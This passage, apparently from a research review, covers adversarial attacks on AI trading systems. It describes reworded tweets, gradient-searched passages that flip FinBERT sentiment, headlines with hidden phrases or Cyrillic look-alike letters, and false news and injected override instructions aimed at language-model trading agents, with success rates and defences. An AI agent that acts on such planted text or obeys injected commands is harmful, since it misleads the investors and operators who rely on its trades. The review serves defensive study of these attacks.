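3. The trading agent trains in these markets. It does not see the shift, so another network estimates the state of the market from recent data, and the agent bases its actions on that estimate. This is the "Bayesian" part of the method.
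4. Each side trains against the average of its opponent's past strategies, which stops the two from endlessly chasing each other's latest change.

The adversary can't choose prices directly and is limited to scenarios that are plausible, according to the generator, for some state of the economy. The quality of the training therefore depends on the generator. Xia and colleagues' generator reproduced the correlations in real data more closely than five existing generators.

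The test used real prices of nine funds, which hold shares, metals, natural gas, a range of commodities, and the yen and the pound. Xia and colleagues trained on data up to 2017, chose settings using data from 2018 to 2020, and tested on data from 2021 to 2024. The averages below are across the nine funds and come from their results. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak.

| Strategy | Average annual return | Average maximum drawdown |
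|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −0.2% | 36% |
| Deep Q-network | 9.7% | 25% |
| Adversary perturbs inputs directly | 8.9% | 21% |
| Generator with random shifts | 12.0% | 23% |
| Generator with adversary | 16.5% | 18% |

The last two rows isolate the adversary's contribution. Training against the adversary gave a higher return and a smaller drawdown than training with random shifts on all nine funds. An adversary that perturbed the agent's inputs directly, without the generator, made the agent more cautious but on average less profitable than an ordinary deep Q-network. This suggests that the adversary needs to create coherent bad markets rather than arbitrary errors in the inputs.

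This is the only market-condition experiment that used real prices, but its evidence is still thin. Three of the nine funds hold US shares and tend to move together, and the test covers a single stretch of history. The test probably ended well before the end of 2024, because holding the S&P 500 fund earned 7.7 per cent a year according to the paper, while the index rose about 57 per cent between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, or 14 per cent a year by the paper's formula. The claim that the method copes with the COVID pandemic also needs qualifying, because the crash of March 2020 falls in the data used to choose settings, and the "pandemic" phase in the test is the inflation and rising interest rates of 2022.

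### Bad conditions and deliberate manipulation

A market maker that can withstand the worst price drift within a range has some protection against manipulation. A manipulator can exploit a market maker by selling it many shares and then pushing the price down, which causes a loss proportional to its inventory. In Spooner and Savani's tests, the market maker's final inventory was typically about two units from zero after adversarial training, compared with seven or eight after ordinary training. The same price push would therefore cost the adversarially trained market maker about a quarter as much.

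The protection is limited because the adversary moves the price gradually. A drift of 5 shifts the price by 0.025 in one step, less than a fifth of a typical random movement of 0.14. The damage builds up over many steps, which gives the market maker time to reduce its inventory. The training does not prepare it for a manipulator who moves the price sharply just after a trade, before it can reduce its inventory.

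Spoofing has no effect on the market makers in these simulations only because, like the one in Gu and colleagues' model, they never read the order book. They see the time and their own inventory, and the simulation gives them the true market price. If a market maker did read the book, training against a bad drift would not teach it which orders to distrust.

In other ways, the adversary is more dangerous than a real manipulator. It changes the whole market for free and has access to the market maker's exact inventory. Its only objective is to cause losses, whereas a manipulator usually wants a profit and has to pay for the orders that move the price. Training against this adversary could make a market maker more cautious than necessary.

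Reinforcement learning can produce manipulators with realistic motives. Byrd trained an agent to seek profit, and it learned to spoof without instruction. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies traders who move the price by buying and selling, and identifies non-linear market impact as one possible source of manipulation. If an order's lasting effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, buying 100 shares one at a time raises the price by 100 small steps, while selling them in a single block lowers it by only 10. The trader may then be able to profit from the price rise it created. According to the paper, estimation errors can severely undermine such opportunities. None of the market-making models includes a trader of this kind. In Yang and Xu's simulation, only the market maker's own trades move the price, and every unit has the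 same effect.

Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, propose a different defence, which records an agent's normal experience, flags any new situation that differs too much from it, and replaces the suspicious data with an average of the most similar past cases. They wrote with high-frequency trading in mind but tested the method on four simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In a market, it might catch a falsified price feed like Faghan and colleagues', but it might also reject the first minutes of a real crash. It has no false data to replace when the attacker is a rival trader, because the rival's orders are really in the book and the agent can trade with them.

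Faghan and colleagues expected risk-averse reinforcement learning methods to be of limited use against attackers, because they address accidental disturbances. No published experiment appears to have tested this by exposing an adversarially trained market maker to a manipulator who places real orders. Ataiefard and Hemmati suggest using their attacker to develop a defence but do not try it. A convincing test would need a market maker that reads the order book, an attacker that pays for its trades and sees only public data, and a random trader with the same budget for comparison.

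## 2022 to 2026: Altered tweets and headlines

Attackers can tamper with a trading program's text input more easily than with its prices. Trading against the program costs money, and falsifying its price feed requires access to a private connection, but anyone can post a tweet, and a company can word its own press releases as it likes. A trader can check a suspicious price against a second source but can't check a tweet's wording this way, because there is no correct version. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* therefore assumes that attackers can add tweets to a predictor's input but can't alter the numbers it receives.

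### From a headline to an order

Some predictors, such as StockNet, take in text and prices together and produce a single forecast. Others first turn the text into a sentiment score. The trading system that Rizvani and colleagues built to study manipulated headlines does this in four steps:

1. A language model decides which of ten large US stocks a headline is about, or discards the headline.
2. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, scores the headline from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news).
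3. The system averages each stock's scores for the day, then averages the last seven daily figures to get a smoothed score s̄.
4. It combines s̄ with Δ, the return that an LSTM expects from past prices:

Σ = w_p Δ + w_n s̄.

The weights w_p and w_n add up to 1. The system then applies the earlier threshold rule to Σ instead of Δ, so it buys if Σ is above τ.

An expected daily return is usually 0.01 or less, while a sentiment score can easily be 0.5, so both inputs matter only if the news weight w_n is very small. Suppose w_n is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the expected return is 0.002. With a smoothed sentiment of 0.50, Σ = 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.012, and the system buys. With a sentiment of 0.30, Σ ≈ 0.008, and it keeps its cash.

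### One reworded tweet

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, the attacker copies a real tweet about a stock, replaces one word with a near-synonym and posts the result as a quote tweet. The original stays in the predictor's input beside the copy. Because the copy mentions the same stock in nearly the same words, it is likely to pass the filter that collects relevant tweets. The attacker can add the copy only on the day of the forecast and can't change tweets from earlier days.

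The attacker looks for the combination of tweet, word and synonym that increases the predictor's loss most. A budget limits the number of tweets and the number of words in each. The choices are yes-or-no and so have no gradient. The researchers therefore let each one take any value between 0 and 1, improved the values by gradient steps, and then kept the tweet and word with the highest values. This "joint" search needs about four rounds. An "alternating" version tries tweets and words one at a time and uses gradients only for the synonym. Both need full access to the predictor.

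The researchers tested StockNet and two simpler networks on the dataset of 88 US stocks described earlier. The table gives the share of correct forecasts that became wrong after one added tweet with one replaced word:

| Predictor | Random choices | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

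Larger budgets raised the success rate only slightly. Deleting a word worked less well than replacing one, and against FinLSTM it was hardly better than deleting a word at random. Replacing the original tweet was far more effective than adding an altered copy, but an outsider can't edit other people's tweets.

The test covers only forecasts that were correct to begin with. A real attacker doesn't know which forecasts are correct, and flipping a wrong one makes it right. If the attack flips the same share q of right and wrong forecasts, a predictor's accuracy a falls by q(2a − 1). StockNet's accuracy is about 58 per cent and q is 16.8 per cent, so it would lose 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for random choices. That loss is about a third of StockNet's edge over a coin toss.

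To estimate the attack's financial cost, the researchers simulated an investor with $10,000 who splits the money equally each day among the stocks that StockNet predicts will rise, sells them the next day and never bets on a fall. The attack cost this investor an additional $3,200 over about two years. The paper gives the difference as "75%-43%" without saying whether these are final values, profits or losses. The word "additional" suggests that the attack increased a loss the investor would have made anyway.

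The $3,200 is hard to interpret for two other reasons. The test set contains 13 per cent of the examples, in seven separate periods, so the investor either traded for only a fraction of the two years or also traded on StockNet's training data. The simulation has no comparison with randomly reworded tweets, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the choice of words.

### High success rates on sentiment labels

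Later attacks used language models to write the misleading text. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, had GPT-4o paraphrase financial sentences to mislead FinBERT and a larger financial model, FinGPT. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, by tommijohnsen, appears to describe the same attack. GPT-4o checked that each paraphrase kept the sentiment of the original. On Financial PhraseBank, a standard set of sentences from financial news, the paraphrases changed FinBERT's label for 30 per cent of the sentences and FinGPT's for 22 per cent. On two other datasets, they changed FinBERT's label for about half.

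Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report a much higher figure, 93.4 per cent, for a method they call ChameleonAttack. Despite the title, this figure measures sentiment labels, not price forecasts, and the experiments include no trades. The 93.4 per cent is the highest result in a large table, for FinBERT on positive tweets. FinBERT's other results are between 91.3 and 93.3 per cent, and those for RoBERTa, a general language model, are around 85 per cent.

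ChameleonAttack appends a passage to the original text without changing the text itself. The first stage searches for a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that pushes the model towards the wrong label. Like the tweet attack, it makes the choice between tokens continuous. Each position in the string starts as a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary and is gradually forced back to a single token. The resulting string is gibberish, so in the second stage another language model turns it into fluent prose. On Financial PhraseBank, the fluent passages succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time and the gibberish 93.1 per cent. When random search replaced the optimisation, the success rate was only 12.3 per cent.

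The claim that the altered text keeps its meaning is the weak point. Liu and colleagues tested it by comparing numerical representations of the original and altered text, which had a similarity of 0.85 out of 1. Two sentences can score high on this measure and still report opposite news, since "profit rose" and "profit fell" differ by only one word. If an added passage mentions a new problem at the company, a change in the model's output from positive to negative may be correct. The paraphrase attack, which did check the sentiment, succeeded 30 per cent of the time on the same dataset, although it also used a weaker search.

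ChameleonAttack requires the model's weights. Anyone can download FinBERT, so this is less of an obstacle than with a private order-book predictor. However, a firm may have retrained its copy, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the passages work on a model the attacker hasn't seen.

They also attacked three financial agents built on general language models. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 89 to 36 per cent. These results probably measure sentiment too, because the researchers drew the agents' questions from the same sentiment datasets, and no stock predictor discussed so far approaches 89 per cent accuracy on daily price movements.

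FinBERT can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its label when the meaning changes. In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) replaced a key term in each of 317 sentences with its financial opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and left the company and numbers unchanged. FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of them (91 per cent). For example, it rated a rise in operating costs as good news, apparently because of the word "rose". A defence that trains a model to keep its label when the wording changes could make the model even less sensitive to words that should change the label.

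### Headlines altered for one day

Rizvani and colleagues measured what such errors cost a trading system. Their system started with $1 million and traded from February 2024 to April 2025. It gained 19.2 per cent after trading costs, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version that did not use news.

The attacker knows one stock the system trades and can alter the headlines about it on a single day, but doesn't know the models or the trading rules. One attack replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes. A reader sees the usual name, but the language model no longer recognises the company, and the system discards the headline. The other attack adds a short negative phrase that is hidden from readers by the web page's code but processed by FinBERT along with the headline.

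With FinBERT, the look-alike letters prevented the system from matching 99.1 per cent of headlines to the right stock. The hidden phrase reversed the sentiment of 65.6 per cent of headlines (67 per cent in the paper's introduction). This measure understates the effect, because headlines that were already negative couldn't count as reversals. For example, nine headlines about Nvidia on 1 August 2024 had an average score of 0.50. The hidden phrase lowered all nine scores to below −0.5, but only seven counted as reversals.

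The researchers reran the 14 months for each stock and each day with at least one headline:

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in total return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The worst case would leave the system with a gain of 1.5 per cent. The 17.7-point fall is for the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes it as a fall in annual returns and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) repeats this. The annualised return falls by 15 points, from 16.3 to 1.3 per cent.

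### Why the error rates and the losses differ

The error rate of 99 per cent covers only the headlines the attacker altered, so it is compatible with an average loss of under 4 points. In each rerun, the attacker altered the news about one stock on one day, out of about 4,200 such combinations.

The system then dilutes the error by averaging scores over seven days. The hidden phrase lowered Nvidia's average for 1 August from 0.50 to −0.89, a drop of 1.39, but the smoothed score falls by only a seventh of that, or 0.20. If the score was 0.50 on the other six days, the smoothed score drops to 0.30 and is still positive. As in the worked example above, this cancels a purchase only if the combined signal was already close to the threshold. The error also lasts longer, because the altered day stays in the average for a week.

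The losses are surprisingly large after this dilution. If each position takes a tenth of the capital, missing one purchase costs 3.67 per cent of the capital only if the stock rises by 37 per cent. Most of the loss must come from later trades, which diverge after a missed purchase just as they did when the same group altered a single price. The largest loss came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, early in the test, which left more than a year for the difference to grow. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later produced the largest gain, 4.6 points. An attacker who can't see the system's holdings can't tell which of these two days will produce the loss.

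The average loss is too large to reflect the value of the missing news. The system lost 11.3 points when it ignored all news for 14 months, and an average of 3.67 points, nearly a third as much, when it missed one stock's headlines for one day. The direction of the error also made little difference. Look-alike letters hide both good and bad news, but they did slightly more damage than a phrase that always lowers the score, and the worst case was the same for both.

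As with the altered prices, the undisturbed run may have been lucky, which would explain why losses from look-alike letters outweighed gains by about ten to one. A news-feed outage that dropped the same headlines would have done the same damage. This backtest therefore needs the same kind of random control as the price attack, with small random changes to the sentiment score.

### Other language models

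In mid-2025, the researchers tested nine other models in place of FinBERT. The table shows five of the ten models. Its last two columns give the average absolute change in total return.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, before and after look-alikes | Sentiment reversed by hidden phrase | Change, look-alikes | Change, hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90% → 1% | 66% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
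| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 91% → 11% | 85% | 3.9 points | 4.0 points |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 95% → 46% | 86% | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 95% → 50% | 43% | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| O3 | 16.8% | 97% → 88% | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

OpenAI's O3 resisted the attack best because it usually recognised the Cyrillic letters and read the name correctly. Rizvani and colleagues point out that the models with the highest returns were among the most vulnerable, so a firm may have to give up some profit for safety. But the returns differ by only a few points in a single backtest, which is too little evidence to establish such a trade-off.

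In the trading results for all nine of these models, the share of days on which look-alikes affected the system equals the fall in the share of matched headlines, to within a tenth of a point. That would be a remarkable coincidence in separate trading simulations, since many days have several headlines. The losses from the hidden phrase also follow the models' weakness to look-alikes more closely than their weakness to the phrase itself. For example, O3 Pro reversed its sentiment twice as often as GPT-5, but its return changed by almost the same amount. The evidence that the attacks mislead other models is therefore better than the evidence of how much money they lose as a result.

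### Would the altered text reach a trader?

An outsider can't edit a Reuters headline. The attacker would need to be a rogue editor, publish the news themselves or intercept it on its way to the trader.

Rizvani and colleagues then checked whether common software would remove the alterations under its default settings, which a firm can change. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio, three popular tools for extracting text from web pages, kept the hidden phrase, while a fourth, newspaper3k, removed it. None of the four replaced look-alike letters. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB and the backtesting program Backtrader also did little or no cleaning. The researchers notified the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

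The researchers also surveyed 27 of the 83 finance professionals they invited. Nine said their organisation used or planned to use AI to score news sentiment. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic, and nine very realistic, that manipulated or malicious news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The question didn't mention invisible changes, so respondents may have been thinking of ordinary false reports. Sixteen said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare their news, but the researchers don't know whether those companies clean it. The backtest didn't test this, because the researchers altered the Refinitiv headlines after delivery.

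### Cleaning and cross-checking text

The only defence that Rizvani and colleagues tested converts Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters. It stopped the attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Its success was almost guaranteed, because it reverses the same list of substitutions that the attack used.

Other alphabets and symbols also contain look-alikes. Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't help, because it merges different encodings of the same character, and a Cyrillic "a" is officially a different letter from a Latin one. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written text, therefore used a table of look-alikes covering Cyrillic, Greek and several other sets of characters. Cleaning text just before the model read it was an effective defence, but cleaning the training data as well removed the altered examples that the model could have learned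 from.

A longer table of character replacements introduces errors of its own. The vertical bar can stand in for a lower-case L, but genuine Refinitiv headlines use it as a separator, so replacing every bar would damage them. A system could instead hold back any headline that mixes alphabets within one word, since such mixing should be rare in English financial news.

Nobody has measured how well stripping hidden markup protects a trading system. A program that deletes the formatting codes before removing the hidden words between them turns those words into ordinary text. A program that removes elements marked as invisible can still miss text that has a font size of zero or matches the background colour. Since headlines rarely need formatting, rejecting any that contain it may be safer than trying to identify every way of hiding text.

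Cleaning can't stop the reworded tweets or ChameleonAttack, because they use ordinary, visible words. Liu and colleagues tested three other defences on FinBERT. ChameleonAttack's success rate fell from 92.5 per cent to 88 per cent with a filter for improbable text, 85 per cent with a trained detector and 75 per cent with adversarial training. The researchers don't report how often the filter and detector rejected genuine text, or how accurately the retrained model classified genuine text.

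Comparing the same headline from two suppliers would expose a change made on the way to one of them. It wouldn't help if the publisher's version was altered, because both suppliers would pass on the same text. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which studies an attack using plainly worded false reports, likewise stresses that the independence of sources matters more than their number. It proposes checking independent sources as a defence but doesn't measure how well this works. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of fifteen published trading-agent designs both verifies where a report came from and checks it against other sources.

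Firms would also need better records to investigate an attack. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of trading agents generally don't record which inputs each decision used and where they came from. Without such a record, a firm that discovers an altered headline can't tell which of its trades depended on it.

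## 2025 to 2026: False information and language-model trading agents

In the trading system that Rizvani and colleagues attacked, headlines could affect trades only through a sentiment score. Fixed rules averaged this score over a week and combined it with a price forecast. An agent built on a general language model receives prices, headlines and current holdings as a single text and gives none of them a fixed weight, so one false sentence can outweigh everything else. Ordinary investors already use such agents. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

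### How the agent reaches a decision

Wang and Saxena built a simple agent of this kind for their experiments. It consists of about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and makes one decision per stock per day:

1. The program writes out the trading rules. The model should lean towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages, and may own only one stock at a time.
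2. The program adds the latest prices, several technical indicators, the current position and the available cash.
3. It adds the day's news as plain text.
4. The model replies with "buy", "sell" or "hold", a number of shares, a price at which to take profits, a price at which to cut losses, and a short explanation.

Suppose a stock trades at $105 and its two averages are $101 and $98. The trend is upwards, so the model would normally buy. If the news reports that the chief executive has been arrested, the prompt contains a reason to buy and a reason not to, but no rule for choosing between them. This agent has no tools, so it can't look the story up.

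### Faults inside the agent

Larger agents also keep records and call outside tools, which gives an attacker more to corrupt. *TradeTrap* tested two of them on about 100 Nasdaq stocks in October 2025, starting with $5,000 and charging no trading costs. One agent chooses its own tools and the other follows a fixed sequence of steps. The researchers corrupted one of the four components described earlier at a time, but they report no attack on trade execution. The table gives the return for the month:

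| Fault | Tool-choosing agent, clean | Tool-choosing agent, attacked | Fixed-sequence agent, clean | Fixed-sequence agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not given | 5.83% |
| Reversed instructions in the prompt | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Invented trades in the agent's memory | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Wrong report of current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

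The last row shows how a small fault can spread to the whole portfolio. The false report always showed the fixed-sequence agent owning a certain stock, so the agent kept selling shares it didn't have. This built up a short position, which is a bet that the price will fall, while the market was rising, and $5,000 became $1,929. For the tool-choosing agent, the report always showed no holding, so the agent kept buying the same stock and earned more than usual because the price rose. The attack took away the agents' control of their positions, but whether they gained or lost money depended on the market. In a falling market, the short position would have made money and the repeated purchases would have lost it.

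The 61 per cent loss was also possible only with a very permissive broker. The agent's positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, and a normal borrowing limit would have stopped the selling much earlier. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that trading firms check their records against the broker's every day, which should expose a false holding. No study it reviewed has tested whether this check catches injected faults.

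In another experiment, the researchers replaced the agent's source of prices. On 22 October the new source listed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, around 60 per cent too low, and the agent bought both. The next day the prices jumped back and the agent reported selling everything. On the third day it reported that it still owned nine Apple shares, which *TradeTrap* attributes to the model losing track of its portfolio. The Apple sale may instead never have gone through. The agent reported $5,668 in cash after the sales and $3,353 a day later, close to what it would have had without the Apple sale.

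The false-news result for the fixed-sequence agent is impossible to interpret. *TradeTrap* describes the 5.83 per cent return as close to the clean result, but the clean returns in its other tables are below 1 per cent. Compared with those, false news would have multiplied the agent's profit by six. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance, because the researchers report no repeated runs and the test lasted only one month.

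### False news and injected instructions

Most of these faults require access to the operator's software. Wang and Saxena study a much weaker attacker, who can only post text on public sites that the agent's news software reads, such as X or Reddit. This attacker doesn't know the agent's model or prompt and has no money to trade with.

The experiments cover 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. Wang and Saxena recorded the agent's decision with ordinary news, then added one short text and counted a success if the action or the number of shares changed at all. When they reran the agent 150 times with nothing added, the decision never changed.

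| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claim about market mood | 51% |
| Claim of authority over the agent | 23% |
| Command to override its instructions | 17% |
| Attempt to bypass trading limits | 9% |
| Attempt to misuse tools | 7% |

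Attacks using false information (the upper five rows) succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, and those using injected instructions succeeded 14 per cent of the time. The second average rises to 16 per cent without the attempts to misuse tools, which could not work as intended because the agent had no tools.

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's task. The agent's prompt gives it a fixed goal, and a command to ignore that goal conflicts with the rest of its input. A false report creates no such conflict, because the agent is supposed to trade on news and can follow its rules perfectly while doing what the attacker wants. A firm that tests its agent only against injected instructions would therefore miss the more effective attack.

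The explanation is plausible, but the two groups overlap, because the one-sided texts also instruct the agent to decide on the listed evidence alone. Wang and Saxena also used fixed texts. An attacker who revised the texts based on the agent's responses might find instructions that work better.

The study did not test the effect of adding harmless text, so some of the 62 per cent could come from adding any financial text. A smaller experiment suggests this effect is limited. When the false item named a company other than the one being traded, only 7 per cent of decisions changed, and most of those involved Nvidia, whose business is closely tied to other technology companies.

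The 62 per cent figure is also not an error rate, because a genuine report of an arrest should change a trader's decision too, and nobody can tell a false report from a genuine one by the text alone. An agent that scored zero on this test would be ignoring the news. Wang and Saxena similarly argue that a filter that judges only an item's wording can't block convincing false reports without also blocking real ones.

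### Named sources and urgent wording

Two false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One said that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Wang and Saxena then edited the arrest report without changing its claim. Its success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when they removed the named source, and also when they removed the words that made it sound urgent. Describing reports as unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 per cent.

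Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one report, tested on one stock with five runs. The model's randomness setting was close to zero, so the five runs were nearly identical. They also cite work by Lu and Zhang on forecasting models, in which the claimed publisher made no difference. Repeating the edits on many reports and all 15 stocks would be easy and would resolve much of the uncertainty.

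The false report still succeeded every time on three stocks when the researchers added 240 other headlines. But those headlines came from a pool of twelve general items about the market, and none mentioned the alleged arrest. A real arrest would soon produce more reports, and a false report would probably draw a denial, which none of the tests included.

### What the agent was about to do

The attacks' success depended heavily on what the agent would have decided without them. Invented indicators changed 91 per cent of hold decisions and 12 per cent of buy decisions. False facts changed 69 per cent of hold decisions and 100 per cent of buy decisions.

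Much of this follows from how the study counts successful attacks. The invented indicators suggested that the price would rise. An agent that already planned to buy had no reason to change its decision, so its purchase counts as a failed attack even though it suits the attacker. The same bias probably explains why good news seemed more powerful than bad. A false report of strong earnings changed 71 per cent of decisions and a false report of weak earnings changed 22 per cent, but most of the agents had no shares to sell in response to bad news.

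The perfect scores may also include sales that the agent could not make. It owned no shares in the main test, and its prompt describes selling as a way to close an existing position. The study counts a switch from "hold" to "sell" as a success, and ten of the 15 stocks started from "hold", so the arrest report probably produced many successes of this kind.

The changes were usually in the intended direction. Among successful attacks that used invented events, 87 per cent produced exactly the action the attacker wanted. Most of the others cancelled a planned purchase, which also helps an attacker who wants less buying. With vague claims about market mood, the action matched the attacker's aim 52 per cent of the time, which is close to random.

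When the agent owned shares, no attack changed its decision, because it had already decided to sell. It chose to sell all five stocks tested, whether the position was at a profit or a loss. The tests therefore don't show whether false news can make an agent sell shares it would otherwise keep, which is the case that matters most in a crash.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* does test that case. Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each managed an existing position. All three sold their entire position after a single invented headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cut the market value of Emulex, a network-equipment company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

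### Larger models and reasoning models

Wang and Saxena also ran their five strongest attacks on two more capable models, using five stocks:

| Model | False facts | Market mood | Invented indicators | Agreeing sources | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o completely resisted the invented indicators, apparently because they contradicted the real ones in the same prompt. False facts still worked 93 per cent of the time; a made-up arrest, for example, contradicts nothing else in the prompt.

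GPT-5, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, had almost the same average as GPT-4o. Wang and Saxena take this to mean that reasoning is no defence. But false facts changed GPT-5's decisions less than half as often, and the arrest report had no effect on the two stocks it had not planned to buy. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on invented indicators, but that result covers only one text and five stocks. The researchers couldn't reduce GPT-5's randomness and don't report how often its decisions changed between runs without an attack, so some of the 45 per cent may be ordinary variation.

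How the researchers presented the false text made a bigger difference to one model than any of this. In the main experiments, they put it at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top, the model changed its decision 46 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 34 to 60 per cent, while the rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at around 70 per cent. Both the label and the position differed, so it is unclear which mattered. A real attacker would not supply the label, so the 62 per cent in the main experiments may be too low for a live news feed.

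Splitting the work among several models helped in some arrangements but not in others, as discussed with the defences in the next section.

### Small edits to bitcoin news

An attacker may not need to invent an event. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, made small changes to real financial news and tested them on an agent that traded bitcoin once a day from 1 March to 29 April 2023. Their program works in rounds:

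1. It takes a real news item and alters one aspect, such as a figure, the cause of an event, the company involved or the direction of a price move.
2. Two other models check that the result is still close to the original and hard to recognise as false. If it is too easy to recognise, the program rewrites it in a different style.
3. The agent searches a store of real and altered news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold.
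4. The program records which kinds of edit changed the decision and uses them more often in the next round.

An edit type that has worked h times gets a weight of 1 + αh. If α is 1, a type with three past successes is four times as likely to be chosen as one with none.

The altered news changed the agent's decisions on 16 of 60 days (26.67 per cent). *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes this as the share of false items that changed a trade, but it is the share of days, and the agent read several items each day. The best rival method changed decisions on 13 days. With only 60 days, the difference of three could easily be due to chance. One changed trade can also alter the agent's memory and so change later trades, which means the 16 days can't be counted as separate successes.

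One step of the attack adds a psychological bias to the agent's own prompt, for example by telling the model to be overconfident, which an outsider couldn't do. Without this step the attack still changed 14 days, so most of its effect came from the news. An outsider would also struggle to learn which edits had succeeded. Without that feedback, the attack changed 13 days.

Liu and colleagues then gave the agent a summary of the past 30 days of prices, including returns, volatility and the largest recent fall, together with what had followed similar periods. The number of days with changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. They see this as evidence that price history helps an agent resist misleading news. However, the share of altered items among the news the agent retrieved also fell, from 69 to 42 per cent. Exposure fell by 40 per cent and changed decisions by 31 per cent, so the agent may have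 read less false news without becoming any better at judging it.

The effect on profit was even less clear. The agent gained 23.50 per cent without an attack and 22.27 per cent with the attack. Under the three rival attacks it gained between 40 and 53 per cent. The agent gained more than it did without an attack in eight of the ten versions of the attack in the paper, which include those with parts removed. Bitcoin was rising, so a mistaken purchase could easily make money.

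### Agents that look robust because they barely trade

In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs that trading agents that ignore the market aren't misled by it. They gave twelve models six cryptocurrency trading tasks with real historical prices. Each model traded on the original prices and on three altered versions: one with 2 per cent random noise, one with false breakouts (moves that seem to start a trend but don't), and one with false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score out of 100 combines return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and largest loss from a peak.

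| Model | Original prices | Random noise | False breakouts | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Seven of the twelve models, among them Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-8B, scored between 32 and 34.3 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models hardly traded or bought and held, but they don't report the number of trades, which would have confirmed or ruled this out. A model that never traded should get exactly the same score every time, so the small differences suggest a little trading. Still, seven models of very different sizes would be unlikely to get such similar scores if each traded differently.

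Gemma3-27B had the highest score on the original prices, and its score fell furthest, but random noise lowered it much more than the false signals did. Seven models scored higher with the false signals than with the original prices. The false signals were therefore a weak attack, at least on average over six tasks in a single run. Unlike the price changes used by Nehemya and colleagues, they had not been computed against the models.

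Inactivity may also explain some of the apparent robustness in the other studies. In *TradeTrap*, the fixed-sequence agent lost little when the researchers reversed its instructions, but it normally invested only about 21 per cent of its money, compared with 75 per cent for the tool-choosing agent. Wang and Saxena reduced the attack's success rate from 70 to 28 per cent by switching their agent from aggressive to conservative trading. On the three stocks where the agent would have held anyway, the rate fell to zero. Conservative trading could be a sensible precaution, or it could just mean that the agent rarely trades. A fair test would measure how many profitable trades the cautious agent misses.

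### From changed decisions to lost money

Wang and Saxena measured the financial effect in a two-month backtest on six stocks, with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 borrowed. A single false item made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 higher after false good news and $125 higher after false bad news. When they repeated the attack throughout the period, good news left the average account $1,309 better off than without an attack, mostly because of a large gain on the chipmaker Micron. Repeated reports of an arrest left it $309 worse off.

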